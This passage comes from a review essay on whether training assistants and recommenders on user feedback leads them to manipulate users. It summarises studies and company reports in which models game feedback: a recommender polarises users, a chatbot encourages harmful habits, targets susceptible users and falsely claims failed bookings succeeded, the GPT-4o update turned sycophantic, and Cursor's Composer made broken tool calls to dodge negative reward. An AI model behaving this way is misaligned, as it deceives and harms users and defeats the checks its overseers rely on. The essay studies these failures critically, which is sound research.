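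Users change in only one way. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts rises by a random factor, up to a maximum of 75%. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way, and centrists don't change. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation, and they describe their version as greatly simplified.

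The rule matters because a recommender can get more clicks by first showing users posts they oppose. To take an invented factor, if each opposing post multiplies the chance of a click by 1.1, a strong left user who sees 30 left-wing posts and no others clicks on 12 of them on average. If the first seven posts are right-wing instead, they get less than one click but raise the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts to its ceiling. The remaining 23 posts then get about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18.

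The recommender learned this strategy by Q-learning, the method of running reward estimates that Krueger and colleagues also used. For roughly the first quarter of a session with a left-wing user, it showed centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and treated four kinds of user absent from its training in the same way, but it showed centrists what they already liked.

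Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. A recommender exploits user tampering if it ever recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences. The middle phase is good evidence of user tampering, because a left-wing user has only a one-in-ten chance of clicking on a right-wing post. The centrists act as a control, since the recommender could not change their preferences and did not use this strategy on them.

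Tampering may not have gained the recommender many clicks, since a crude rule that showed ten random posts and then only posts from the most-clicked source got a similar number. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because training kept producing the tampering strategy when a mostly harmless one would have got about as many clicks. But about three of the ten random posts come from the opposing side, so the crude rule also polarises people a little, which weakens the comparison.

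This experiment comes closest to testing Russell's claim that algorithms make users more predictable, but Kasirzadeh and Evans did not measure forecast accuracy or entropy. They recorded how often the recommender chose each kind of post at each step and how many clicks it accumulated, averaged over 10,000 sessions per user. Accuracy and entropy can be roughly calculated from their numbers. At a 40% chance of a click, the best forecast is "no click", which is right 60% of the time, and the entropy is 0.97 bits. At the 75% ceiling, the best forecast is "click", which is right 75% of the time, and the entropy is 0.81 bits. For a moderate user who starts at 30%, accuracy rises only from 70% to 75%.

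The simulated users who reached the ceiling became somewhat more predictable, but only as a by-product of rewarding clicks. The experiment also cannot show what kind of change took place, because its users have no beliefs or preferences apart from their chances of clicking.

### Training a chatbot on simulated thumbs-up

Williams and colleagues ran a similar test on chatbots. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Another copy of Llama played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. In each round, the researchers labeled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down. They then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from unpaired good and bad examples, to make the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less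 likely. They repeated this with new conversations from the updated model until ratings stopped rising.

The conversations came from four environments with 28 sub-environments, such as gambling or flight booking. A different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 starting prompts for them.

| Environment | Sub-environments | Starting prompts | Turns | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
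| Therapy-talk | 12, each with two types of user | 76,800 | 1 | To encourage harmful habits |
| Booking-assistance | 4 | 12,800 | 2 | To lie about failed bookings or steer users away from booking |
| Action-advice | 8 | 25,600 | 2 | To nudge hesitant users into harmful actions |
| Political-questions | 4 | 12,800 | 1 | To agree with users, however extreme |

In therapy-talk, users describe a problem such as gambling, theft or violence and give good ratings to replies that support what they want to do. One user, a pharmacist called Dorra, is thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets. The trained assistant told her the plan was clever and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice.

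In the booking-assistance experiment, the booking tool always returned an error that the user could not see. Users gave poor ratings to assistants that admitted the error. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had worked, to keep asking for details as if nothing had happened, or to cast doubt on the plan, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The error messages also included an instruction not to suggest a booking after an error, so an honest assistant could do little to help.

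Users in action-advice are unsure whether to try something for the first time, such as online bingo. After the assistant replies, another model (GPT-4o-mini) estimates how likely the user is to go ahead, and the program uses that estimate to decide at random whether the user does. Users who go ahead have a good experience and may rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The assistant learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.

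In political-questions, the assistant guessed the user's opinion from the question and agreed with it. It did this often before training and more often afterwards.

These habits appeared within a few rounds, although the original model showed little harmful behaviour outside the action-advice and political-questions settings. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in three sizes of Google's Gemma-2 model and with a second training method. This is strong evidence that ordinary training can undo a model's safety training when users reward harmful replies.

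These experiments are weaker evidence that training teaches an assistant to change people. Therapy-talk and political-questions last for one reply, so the assistant can't earn better ratings later by changing the user. In both, it learned to exploit wishes and opinions that users already had. Action-advice comes closer to the invented nudge in the theory section, because the assistant's first reply changes what the user does and that raises later ratings. But the researchers built this rise into the simulation, and they call that part of the set-up unrealistic. They call what they observed "feedback gaming" because "tampering" suggests deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in preferences.

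Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase much beyond the level seen with one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method, so these experiments do not test the theory's prediction that longer horizons make more influence worthwhile.

### Picking out the susceptible 2%

In the runs above, every user rewarded harmful replies, which is implausible in therapy-talk because many people would rather hear a hard truth from a therapist. Williams and colleagues therefore split the users into two groups. Only the users in one group, called susceptible, gave high ratings when the assistant encouraged harmful habits. The assistant saw background notes about each user, which implied that susceptible users were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot and that the other users were independent.

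Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving almost everyone else appropriate advice. Suppose, for illustration, that susceptible users rate a harmful reply 3 points higher than good advice, and everyone else rates it 5 points lower. Giving the harmful reply to everyone would lower the average rating by 4.84 points, but giving it only to the susceptible 2% would raise the average by 0.06. Training can teach the assistant to target those users as long as something in the notes or the conversation distinguishes them from the rest.

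An assistant can also learn to target susceptible users from a cue that does not suggest weakness. In further runs with half of the users susceptible, Williams and colleagues replaced the hints about gullibility with color preferences, red for susceptible users and blue for the others. The assistant learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than with the original notes. The researchers suggest that a safety-trained model may take extra care with a user it has been told is gullible, which slows its discovery of harmful replies that earn high reward.

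Targeting was harder when the cues were weak. With no notes and only subtle differences between the opening messages, the assistant had difficulty distinguishing the groups in one turn but could do so in two. When the opening messages were identical, it had to infer the user's type from the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% with other users.

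At those error rates, targeting would lower the assistant's average score if susceptible users were rare. With the invented scores and a susceptible group of 2%, the assistant would gain 0.045 points on average from the right targets and lose 0.98 from the wrong ones, so training should discourage targeting. Williams and colleagues likewise expect the error rates to depend on how common susceptible users are. Their 2% result therefore depends on reasonably clear cues, which could come from stored memories of past conversations.

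### Safety data, filters and tests

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm. The first was to mix ordinary safety training into every round, using public datasets of replies that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. Harmful behaviour fell only slightly, even when these datasets made up 75% of the training data.

The second was a filter that used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a general instruction, a list of principles, and a five-point harm score with a cut-off at 2. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was consistently best.

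In the booking-assistance task, the filter backfired. The assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had worked and learned to talk users out of booking. Users would probably discover eventually that a booking had failed, but someone persuaded not to travel may never suspect anything. The judge did not detect this, even though it had access to the tool's errors and instructions that hiding them was deceptive.

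The filter failed for a different reason in therapy-talk and political-questions. There the judge caught most of the clearly harmful conversations, and the assistant trained on what remained, much of it borderline. It still learned to produce replies that the judge would have rejected, plausibly because the more encouraging borderline replies earned better ratings and training then made its replies more encouraging still. If so, removing every clearly harmful example is not enough. Using the same judge to block replies before users see them should work better in these two environments, since the judge could recognise the harm.

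Standard tests mostly failed to detect the problem. Williams and colleagues measured how often the model completed sentences with toxic language, and they ran two tests of sycophancy. One checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests an answer. The other checks whether it gives kinder feedback on a poem, argument or mathematical solution when the user claims to have written it or to like it. Training often had little effect on the scores, and it had none when only 2% of therapy-talk users were susceptible.

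The assistant had learned to encourage a particular kind of person in a particular kind of conversation, which quiz questions do not reproduce. Mixing in safety data improved the test scores, but the assistant went on encouraging harmful habits in therapy-talk, so a developer who relied on the scores would have wrongly thought the safety data had worked. Checking replies to prompts like those used in training is more promising, but outside testers usually do not have those prompts. Even with such prompts, a judge can miss subtle nudges, as it did in booking-assistance.

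Williams and colleagues also had a trained assistant write out its reasoning before it replied. The assistant nearly always argued that the harmful advice was good for the user, and it often treated manipulation as acceptable for that purpose. This looks like the planning route to influence. But the researchers point out that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply, so the reasoning does not establish that the assistant was planning.

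### When a model's own replies bias the ratings

Dorra's assistant learned bad habits because users like her rewarded them. A habit can also spread when nobody giving feedback wants it. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) describes how this happens when people compare replies that the model itself wrote. If the better replies also tend to contain some bias, people will keep choosing biased replies, and the feedback will not include their reasons.

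To demonstrate this, they trained a model to answer any prompt containing the words "can you" with either a helpful reply that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four replies to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. In 41% of pairs only the preferred reply mentioned AI, and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. A survey of human raters gave similar figures, 36% and 1.3%.

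When two replies were otherwise alike, GPT-4.1 ranked the one without the word "AI" higher 79% of the time. Yet after standard training on its rankings, the share of replies that mentioned AI rose from 19% to nearly 100%. The covariance formula of Shapira and colleagues explains why. Training makes a trait more common when it correlates with higher reward, even if the trait doesn't cause that reward.

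The same thing happened with nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Tesla and a wish for self-preservation. For these, Hahm and colleagues had the model write several replies and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. In one test, where biased replies were only slightly better than unbiased ones, choosing the best of 16 replies raised the share that mentioned AI from 11% to 33%. The share did not rise when the two kinds of reply were about equally good.

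The bias could also pass to other models through the preference data. Hahm and colleagues took two models with no built-in link between quality and the word "AI" and trained them on the first model's preference data. Mentions of "AI" rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. In a separate test, a reward model learned the bias when only 5% of its training pairs favoured it.

Two existing reward models designed to resist reward hacking slowed the growth of the bias but also held back improvements in quality. With a third, the bias still reached 100%. Repeatedly retraining the reward model on new replies, another known remedy, suppressed the bias by the fifth round but held back quality improvements to a similar degree. The researchers' own detector, which looks for replies that fall into two distinct groups, had a false positive rate of 56%.

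"Tampering" is a misleading word for this, since the model needs no aim and no knowledge that it is in training. Hahm and colleagues built the link between quality and bias into the first model, and they leave open whether ordinary training ever creates such a link. Their experiments also include no changes in users. The result still matters for user feedback, because a thumbs-up, like a comparison, does not record the reason for it. If an assistant's most useful shopping advice also happened to favour one brand, satisfied users could teach it to promote that brand, whether or not their own preferences then shifted towards it.

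### Longer conversations with simulated users

Recent work has moved to longer interactions, though much of it does not measure the assistant's influence on users. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains a small assistant to maximise its average rating over a conversation with a simulated user. It then tests the assistant on 1,024 tasks, each with a checklist of 10 to 12 requirements. The checklists measure whether the assistant does its job better, but would not detect whether it had also learned to make users easier to please.

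*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a recommender using a program that predicts users' engagement from their history. Over ten turns, this recommender achieved more predicted engagement than two alternatives. Because the predictions depend on a user's history, a recommender could in principle raise later engagement by shaping that history. Total engagement alone does not show whether a recommender did this or chose better items.

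*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) tests whether harmless feedback can make an assistant drift. It continuously updates a model on the reactions of simulated users who give only praise and accept refusals without complaint. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) tracks stress, self-reliance and dependence on AI in simulated students over 15 or 50 simulated days. The students have either a chatbot with one of six response styles or no chatbot. A prompt sets each style, so the simulation does not show which style training on approval would produce.

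The reward can also include an effect on the listener. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) introduces a measure of deception called belief misalignment, which matched human judgements better than the other measures tested. Training over several turns with this measure as the reward substantially reduced deception. A direct test of preference shaping would combine these approaches by training an assistant on approval over many turns and measuring users' preferences before and after.

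### How closely simulated users resemble people

Such a test would still depend on how realistic the simulated users are. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four chatbots and rank them, then had GPT-4o play each person using that person's profile. The simulated users reproduced the overall ranking almost exactly but predicted individual preferences poorly. They picked the real person's favourite 32% of the time after holding their own conversations and 40% after reading the person's conversations, compared with 25% by chance. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

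This weakness matters for research on targeting, which depends on differences between individuals. A simulation can show that an assistant will exploit a group of susceptible users, but the researcher has to invent that group and its cues.

The simulated users also reacted differently from real users as conversations went on. In real conversations, Kirk and colleagues found that a more sycophantic message from the user tended to precede a more sycophantic reply, and vice versa. With simulated users, more sycophancy from the user tended to precede less from the chatbot. These are correlations, but they suggest that simulated conversations can fail to show users and chatbots making each other more sycophantic. This flaw is more serious than unnatural wording for research on how assistants and users change one another.

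Simulated users are often too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 of them with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative and more alike, complained less when things went wrong, and often gave higher ratings. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) finds that a common type of simulator writes highly detailed prompts about 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.5% for real users. It also finds that simulated users tend to follow stereotyped paths and vary less than people do. An experiment on predictability would therefore start with users who are more predictable than real ones.

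Results can also depend on which model plays the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that this choice alone changed an assistant's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulated users were worst at standing in for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

The people who build a simulated user also partly determine how easily it gives in to persuasion. *UserLM-R1* (2026) tests its simulated users against 11 manipulative strategies, such as false urgency, meant to make them give up their goals or accept a bad deal. An assistant would gain less from manipulating a user who resists persuasion, so experiments could understate the danger if their simulated users are too stubborn, or overstate it if they are too suggestible.

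### Whether a small minority is enough

Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated feedback does not represent users in general and that a booking tool that always fails is unrealistic. They reply that their argument requires only a few real people who reward harmful replies, because their assistant learned to target such people when they made up 2% of users. They add that real users can give misleading feedback because they enjoy validation, judge a reply before its harm appears, or cannot see an error that the assistant has hidden.

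The scale of deployed assistants supports this reply. Suppose an assistant has a million conversations a day, users rate 1% of them, and 2% of those ratings come from susceptible people. The developer would collect 200 ratings a day from people the assistant might learn to exploit. An assistant may therefore learn more easily from a much rarer group on a popular service than from a 2% minority in a small laboratory experiment.

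But the reply addresses the number of susceptible people better than their behavior. The simulated users rated every response, and their ratings consistently matched the cues in their notes. Real users rate few responses, and someone who welcomes encouragement to gamble might rate it poorly a few days later, after losing money. If susceptible people's ratings are mostly noise, or if nothing in their conversations sets them apart, even a large group of them could teach an assistant very little about how to exploit them.

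The reply is also more convincing for some environments than others. It is convincing for therapy-talk, the only environment where Williams and colleagues ran the 2% test, because it is easy to believe that a few people want permission to do something harmful. It matters little for booking-assistance, where any user can be fooled by an error they cannot see. It is weakest for action-advice, the environment closest to preference shaping. Williams and colleagues suggest that an assistant could learn which people would enjoy a harmful action in the short term and encourage only them, but the users in their 2% test already wanted to do the harmful thing.

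## What companies report when they train on live feedback

Meta, OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, have each described what happened when they trained their assistants on the reactions of real users. All three ran A/B tests, in which a company gives a new version to randomly chosen users and compares them with users who keep the old one.

### Heart reactions at Meta

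Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold on a reply to give it a heart, and about 0.1% of replies get one. Han, Chen and colleagues chose hearts as a reward in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), partly because hearts predicted whether new users would stay. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher.

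This correlation is a weak reason to train on hearts. People who like the chatbot probably give more hearts and also come back more often, so the correlation does not show that earning hearts makes anyone return. Ten percentage points is also 100 times the signal's average of 0.1%, and the largest rise Meta achieved was 0.028 percentage points. Even if earning hearts did make people return, a rise of that size would increase their odds of returning by only about 0.02%, according to the same regression.

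Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which ones would get a heart from users. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it scored the reply with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score for replies to 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often replies got hearts in live tests. Meta had not trained those versions directly on hearts, so the correlation does not show that the score stays accurate once a chatbot is trained to raise it. The reward model was also poor at telling true replies from false ones, and many of the replies it scored highly were warm farewells.

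The team then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All three weighted the reward for helpfulness at 0.7 and the reward for safety at 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The model wrote four replies to each prompt, and training moved it towards the one that scored highest, with a KL penalty for moving too far from the original model. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version received at least a million prompts.

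| Measure | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per message, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scores have no natural zero, and only the gap between two scores matters under the Bradley–Terry formula. Gaps of 0.07 and 0.25 points mean that annotators should prefer a typical reply from the version without hearts about 52% and 56% of the time. The loss is modest but grows with the weight on hearts.

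Training on hearts made the replies more cheerful and taught the model to end conversations. Users often leave a heart as they say goodbye, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot, and it answered that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. The version with the highest weight on hearts repeatedly said goodbye to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions, such as "How can I help you further?"

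These endings may have inflated the result, because the test counted hearts per message. Suppose one conversation in a hundred earns a heart and the chatbot sends ten messages in each, so the rate is 0.1%. If the chatbot cuts every conversation to eight messages and earns the same number of hearts, the rate rises by 25%, to 0.125%, even though users are no happier. Shorter conversations are unlikely to explain the whole gain, since hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people may well enjoy a warmer tone. Hearts per user would still be a better measure than hearts per message.

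The 9.7% gain is also less certain than it looks. Meta randomised users, but its error calculation treats every prompt as an independent trial. Some people leave hearts freely and others never do, so a million prompts carry less information than a million separate people would. If each user sends $m$ prompts and the correlation between one user's prompts is $\rho$, the true variance is larger than the calculated one by a factor of roughly

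$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With ten prompts per user and a correlation of only 0.02, the variance would be 18% larger, enough for the 95% interval around the 9.7% gain to include zero. The 28% gain would remain significant unless the variance were about nine times as large, so there is strong evidence that heavy training on hearts leads to more hearts.

### An over-optimised chatbot

Reward models can fail on the versions trained against them, as another Meta team found. If this happens often, the correlation of 0.95 matters less. *CharacterFlywheel* covers the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team released eight versions to the public between 2024 and 2025 and tested each for seven days. Seven increased use. The largest increases were 8.8% in how often people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them once they had started.

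Version 12 was the exception. On prompts from real users, its replies scored higher on the reward model than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, while the win rate for successful versions was usually 50–65%. But in the live test, people used the characters no more often, and the amount of use among active users fell by 2.9%. On conversations from internal testers, version 12's win rate was only 43.7%, which could have served as a warning. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a sign of over-optimisation.

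*CharacterFlywheel* also reports drift that the reward did not directly cause. The team removed all emojis from the reward model's input so that it could not reward them, but the average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team attributes this to the model imitating the style of earlier turns in a conversation. Correcting a reward model therefore may not remove a habit already present in the training conversations.

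### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT‑4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. The update made ChatGPT flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

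Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and altered how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

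This explanation fits the covariance formula for sycophancy. If the main reward is higher for correcting a false belief and the thumbs reward is higher for endorsing it, shifting weight towards thumbs can turn the covariance from negative to positive. But OpenAI called its account an early assessment, and it did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the sycophancy went away. Thumbs data probably contributed to the sycophancy, but people outside the company cannot tell how much.

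OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before release, and they seemed to like it. Its A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between side-by-side replies, and how much people use the product. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up should get good thumbs ratings whether it has become more useful or more flattering, so the test was a poor check on the new reward. The company's other evaluations also gave good results, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

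Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable tests and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later said this was the wrong call. It published no figures from the A/B tests, so outsiders cannot judge how strongly users favoured the sycophantic version.

In its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In a fuller account published on 2 May, it promised tests for sycophancy and an optional trial phase before some releases, and said it would be willing to block a release over the model's behaviour, but it did not explain how it would measure long-term satisfaction or whether it would train on it. These details matter because training on long-term satisfaction can also reward slow influence. If ChatGPT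 gradually taught someone to dislike criticism, that person might report high satisfaction for years.

### Cursor's fast training loops

Cursor trains two products on live feedback. Cursor Tab predicts what a programmer will do next and shows the prediction in the editor, where the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrates the reward with 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has probability $p$ of being accepted, showing it earns on average

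$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

Tab should therefore show a suggestion only if the programmer has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. The actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the suggestion's size.

Cursor's Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. This speed matters because the training method requires suggestions from the current policy. After each update, data from the old policy no longer give a correct estimate of how to improve the new one.

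The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accept them at a 28% higher rate. Since $0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$, they accept about as many suggestions as before for the same number of requests. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected. This makes the model less distracting, and it does not require any change in the programmers.

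Even so, Tab is closer than a chatbot to the kind of system Russell describes, because it is rewarded for correctly predicting what its user wants to do next. It would earn more reward if programmers wrote more predictable code or became more willing to accept code that was nearly right. Jain does not report whether either change happened, and the acceptance rate alone cannot show it.

Cursor's other product, Composer, is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code on a programmer's instructions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a training loop that can produce a new version every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, and tests it before release. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that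 stayed in users' code rose by 2.28% and the measure of dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The announcement gives no margins of error.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid negative rewards. One involved invalid tool calls, which are faulty commands to read a file or run a program. Composer sometimes produces these, and Cursor originally discarded such examples from the training data. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it received no negative reward for them.

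Composer could learn to make broken calls on hard tasks without any positive reward for them. Suppose that on a hard task it makes a real attempt 90% of the time and a broken call 10% of the time. Most real attempts fail, so training makes them less likely. Broken calls are discarded, so they have no direct effect on training. But the probabilities must add up to 100%, so broken calls can become more common as real attempts become rarer. Jackson and colleagues fixed the problem by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples.

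Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it could not lose points for code it had not written. A question is often the right response to an unclear request, but the reward gave Composer no incentive to stop asking. In Jain's illustrative numbers, a question that earns 0 is better than any edit with less than a 25% chance of success. If the user's answer does not raise that chance above 25%, asking again is still better than editing.

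Cursor's staff noticed through monitoring that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward to stabilise it, but Jackson and colleagues do not give the new formula. Cursor wanted Tab, whose user can carry on typing, to hold back, but Composer's user has asked for an edit and still needs it.

For a later version, Composer 2.5, Cursor added a more precise correction method. One wrong tool call among hundreds has little effect on the reward for a whole task. Cursor therefore inserts a hint where the mistake occurred, such as a list of the available tools, and sees how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model towards those new probabilities for that turn only. Cursor also used this method to adjust Composer's coding and communication style. Developers can use such hints to correct habits that users would overlook or even reward.

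### Learning from conversations and activity logs

A user's next message often gives a reason for their reaction, which a heart or a thumbs-up does not. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method that uses these messages without a reward model or human labels. It works out how the model would have replied if it had already seen the user's next message, then trains the model towards that reply. If a user asks for a shorter answer, for example, the model learns to be brief.

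Training with the method on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, improved scores on standard tests of alignment and instruction following. But it could also teach sycophancy. If a user wrongly objects to a correct answer, a model that has seen the objection may concede, and training would then reward the model for conceding before the user objects.

WildChat is a fixed collection, so its users never interacted with the model that learned from them. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* also uses fixed data in its experiments and leaves continual updating for later. Such experiments can show that user messages are useful for training, but not whether a model and its users would change each other over repeated rounds.

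*Vela* (AllSpark Team, 2026) reports training a model to predict and explain what people do on a social media platform. The team took records of 100,000 users, including their searches, purchases and posts, and hid the later part of each record. They created questions about what each user did next or why, and trained the model on high-scoring answers. The model's score on new questions of the same kinds rose from 51.5 to 63.0, but its score on a separate test of ranking likely purchases rose only from 43.8 to 44.0.

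A model trained this way scores better by predicting people more accurately. It can't make them more predictable, because the actions hidden from it have already happened. It could if a company used the model to choose what people saw and then trained it on what they did next.

### Whether real users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users are trying to get something done and will object, which helps expose the flaw the model was exploiting.

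Some evidence suggests that users notice problems that automated checks miss. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected criticisms from real chatbot conversations and had models revise the replies with and without them. A large model fixed 89% of the problems with the criticism and 70% without it. A small model fixed 53% with it and 26% without.

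The researchers then gave another model pairs of revisions in which only the one informed by the criticism had fixed the problem. This judge preferred the successful revision in only 34% of the large model's pairs and 54% of the small model's. The exact figures are uncertain because a model also labeled which revisions had succeeded, and its labels agreed only weakly with human checks on real conversations. Agreement was good on errors that the researchers had inserted, but the judge still failed to prefer the successful revision in 45% of the large model's pairs there.

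Cursor's own examples support its argument less well. When Composer made a broken tool call, the user may well have been annoyed, but Cursor discarded the example, so any annoyance didn't affect the reward. The reward built from user interactions was encouraging the clarifying questions, and staff caught that problem by watching the rate of edits, which the company tracked separately.

The GPT‑4o update is a harder case for Cursor's argument. Users in the A/B test liked the sycophantic model, so their reactions supported its release. OpenAI was monitoring user feedback when it recognised the failure two days after the full release, so users probably helped expose the problem. But by then the update had reached all of ChatGPT's users, and the sycophancy was blatant. If each version of a model were only slightly more flattering than the last, people might never complain.

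Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true by definition, but it leaves open whether the reward does capture what users want.

Their argument is most convincing when users can check the result. A programmer soon finds out if a command fails or a program will not run. Someone whose business plan the assistant praises may not learn that the praise was undeserved until the business fails, and by then their thumbs-up is already in the training data. Even in programming, users may keep an edit without noticing that it has a security flaw.

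### What live tests leave out

An A/B test can also mislead when users change what they ask for. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two assistants that draft emails. Both succeed on 90% of routine emails, but the new one succeeds on 70% of difficult emails and the old one on 30%. The new assistant also writes more excellent drafts, which encourages people to trust it with harder work. In the second round, eight-ninths of its users ask for a difficult email, compared with one-ninth of the old assistant's users. The new assistant then succeeds 72% of the time overall and the old one 83%, so the test favours the worse assistant.

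Li separates the result of a live test into two parts. Let $\pi_0(S)$ and $\pi_1(S)$ be the shares of requests of type $S$ that the old and new assistants receive, and let $\mu_0(S)$ and $\mu_1(S)$ be their success rates on that type. The difference in overall success is

$$\sum_S \pi_0(S)\,[\mu_1(S)-\mu_0(S)]\;+\;\sum_S [\pi_1(S)-\pi_0(S)]\,\mu_1(S)$$

The first sum compares the assistants on the requests users made to the old assistant, and the second measures the effect of users asking for different things. In the second round of the email example, the sums are +4.4 and −15.6 percentage points, for a total of −11.1.

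The second sum can also be positive. An assistant can raise its success rate by steering people towards easy tasks, for example by offering a simple follow-up or responding in a way that discourages difficult requests. Li describes this as a form of reward hacking. It is also a small-scale influence incentive, because the assistant gets more reward by changing what people ask for than by answering better.

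Composer's clarifying questions could have raised the share of edits that users keep in a similar way. Suppose users keep 90% of Composer's safe edits and 50% of its risky ones. If Composer makes 80 safe edits and 20 risky ones, users keep 82% of them. If it replaces ten of the risky edits with questions, users keep about 86% of the remaining 90, though Composer has done less work and its code is no better. Cursor's reported 2.28% rise in lasting edits is hard to interpret without knowing whether the mix of tasks and the number of edits stayed the same.

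People can change what they ask for without changing what they want. Users may send an assistant easier tasks because they have learned its limits, then ask a better assistant for harder ones. None of the companies reports asking people about their preferences before and after using a new version. They measure hearts, thumbs, lasting edits and time spent. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* similarly reports how long people spend in the app and how many videos they view.

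Companies describe changes in their assistants in much more detail than changes in their users. *CharacterFlywheel*, for instance, tracks twelve features of the replies across 15 versions, and the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%. It does not report whether the people chatting with these characters came to expect more positivity from each other or grew less patient with disagreement.

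The tests were also short. The character chatbots' tests lasted a week each, and OpenAI began withdrawing the GPT‑4o update three days after completing its release. A slow change in users' preferences could easily go unnoticed in that time. Companies could check for such a change by giving both groups in an A/B test the same assistant once the test ends. If the groups still behaved differently, the difference would have to come from the users. None of the companies reports having done this.

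## How people adapt to an assistant's learned behaviour

An assistant's results may improve because its user has learned how to handle it. Researchers who build robots and adaptive controls have long had to separate this kind of learning from the system's own. Some freeze the system and watch the person learn. Others let both learn, and either add comparisons to tell the two apart or give the system a model of how people learn.

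### Freezing the system

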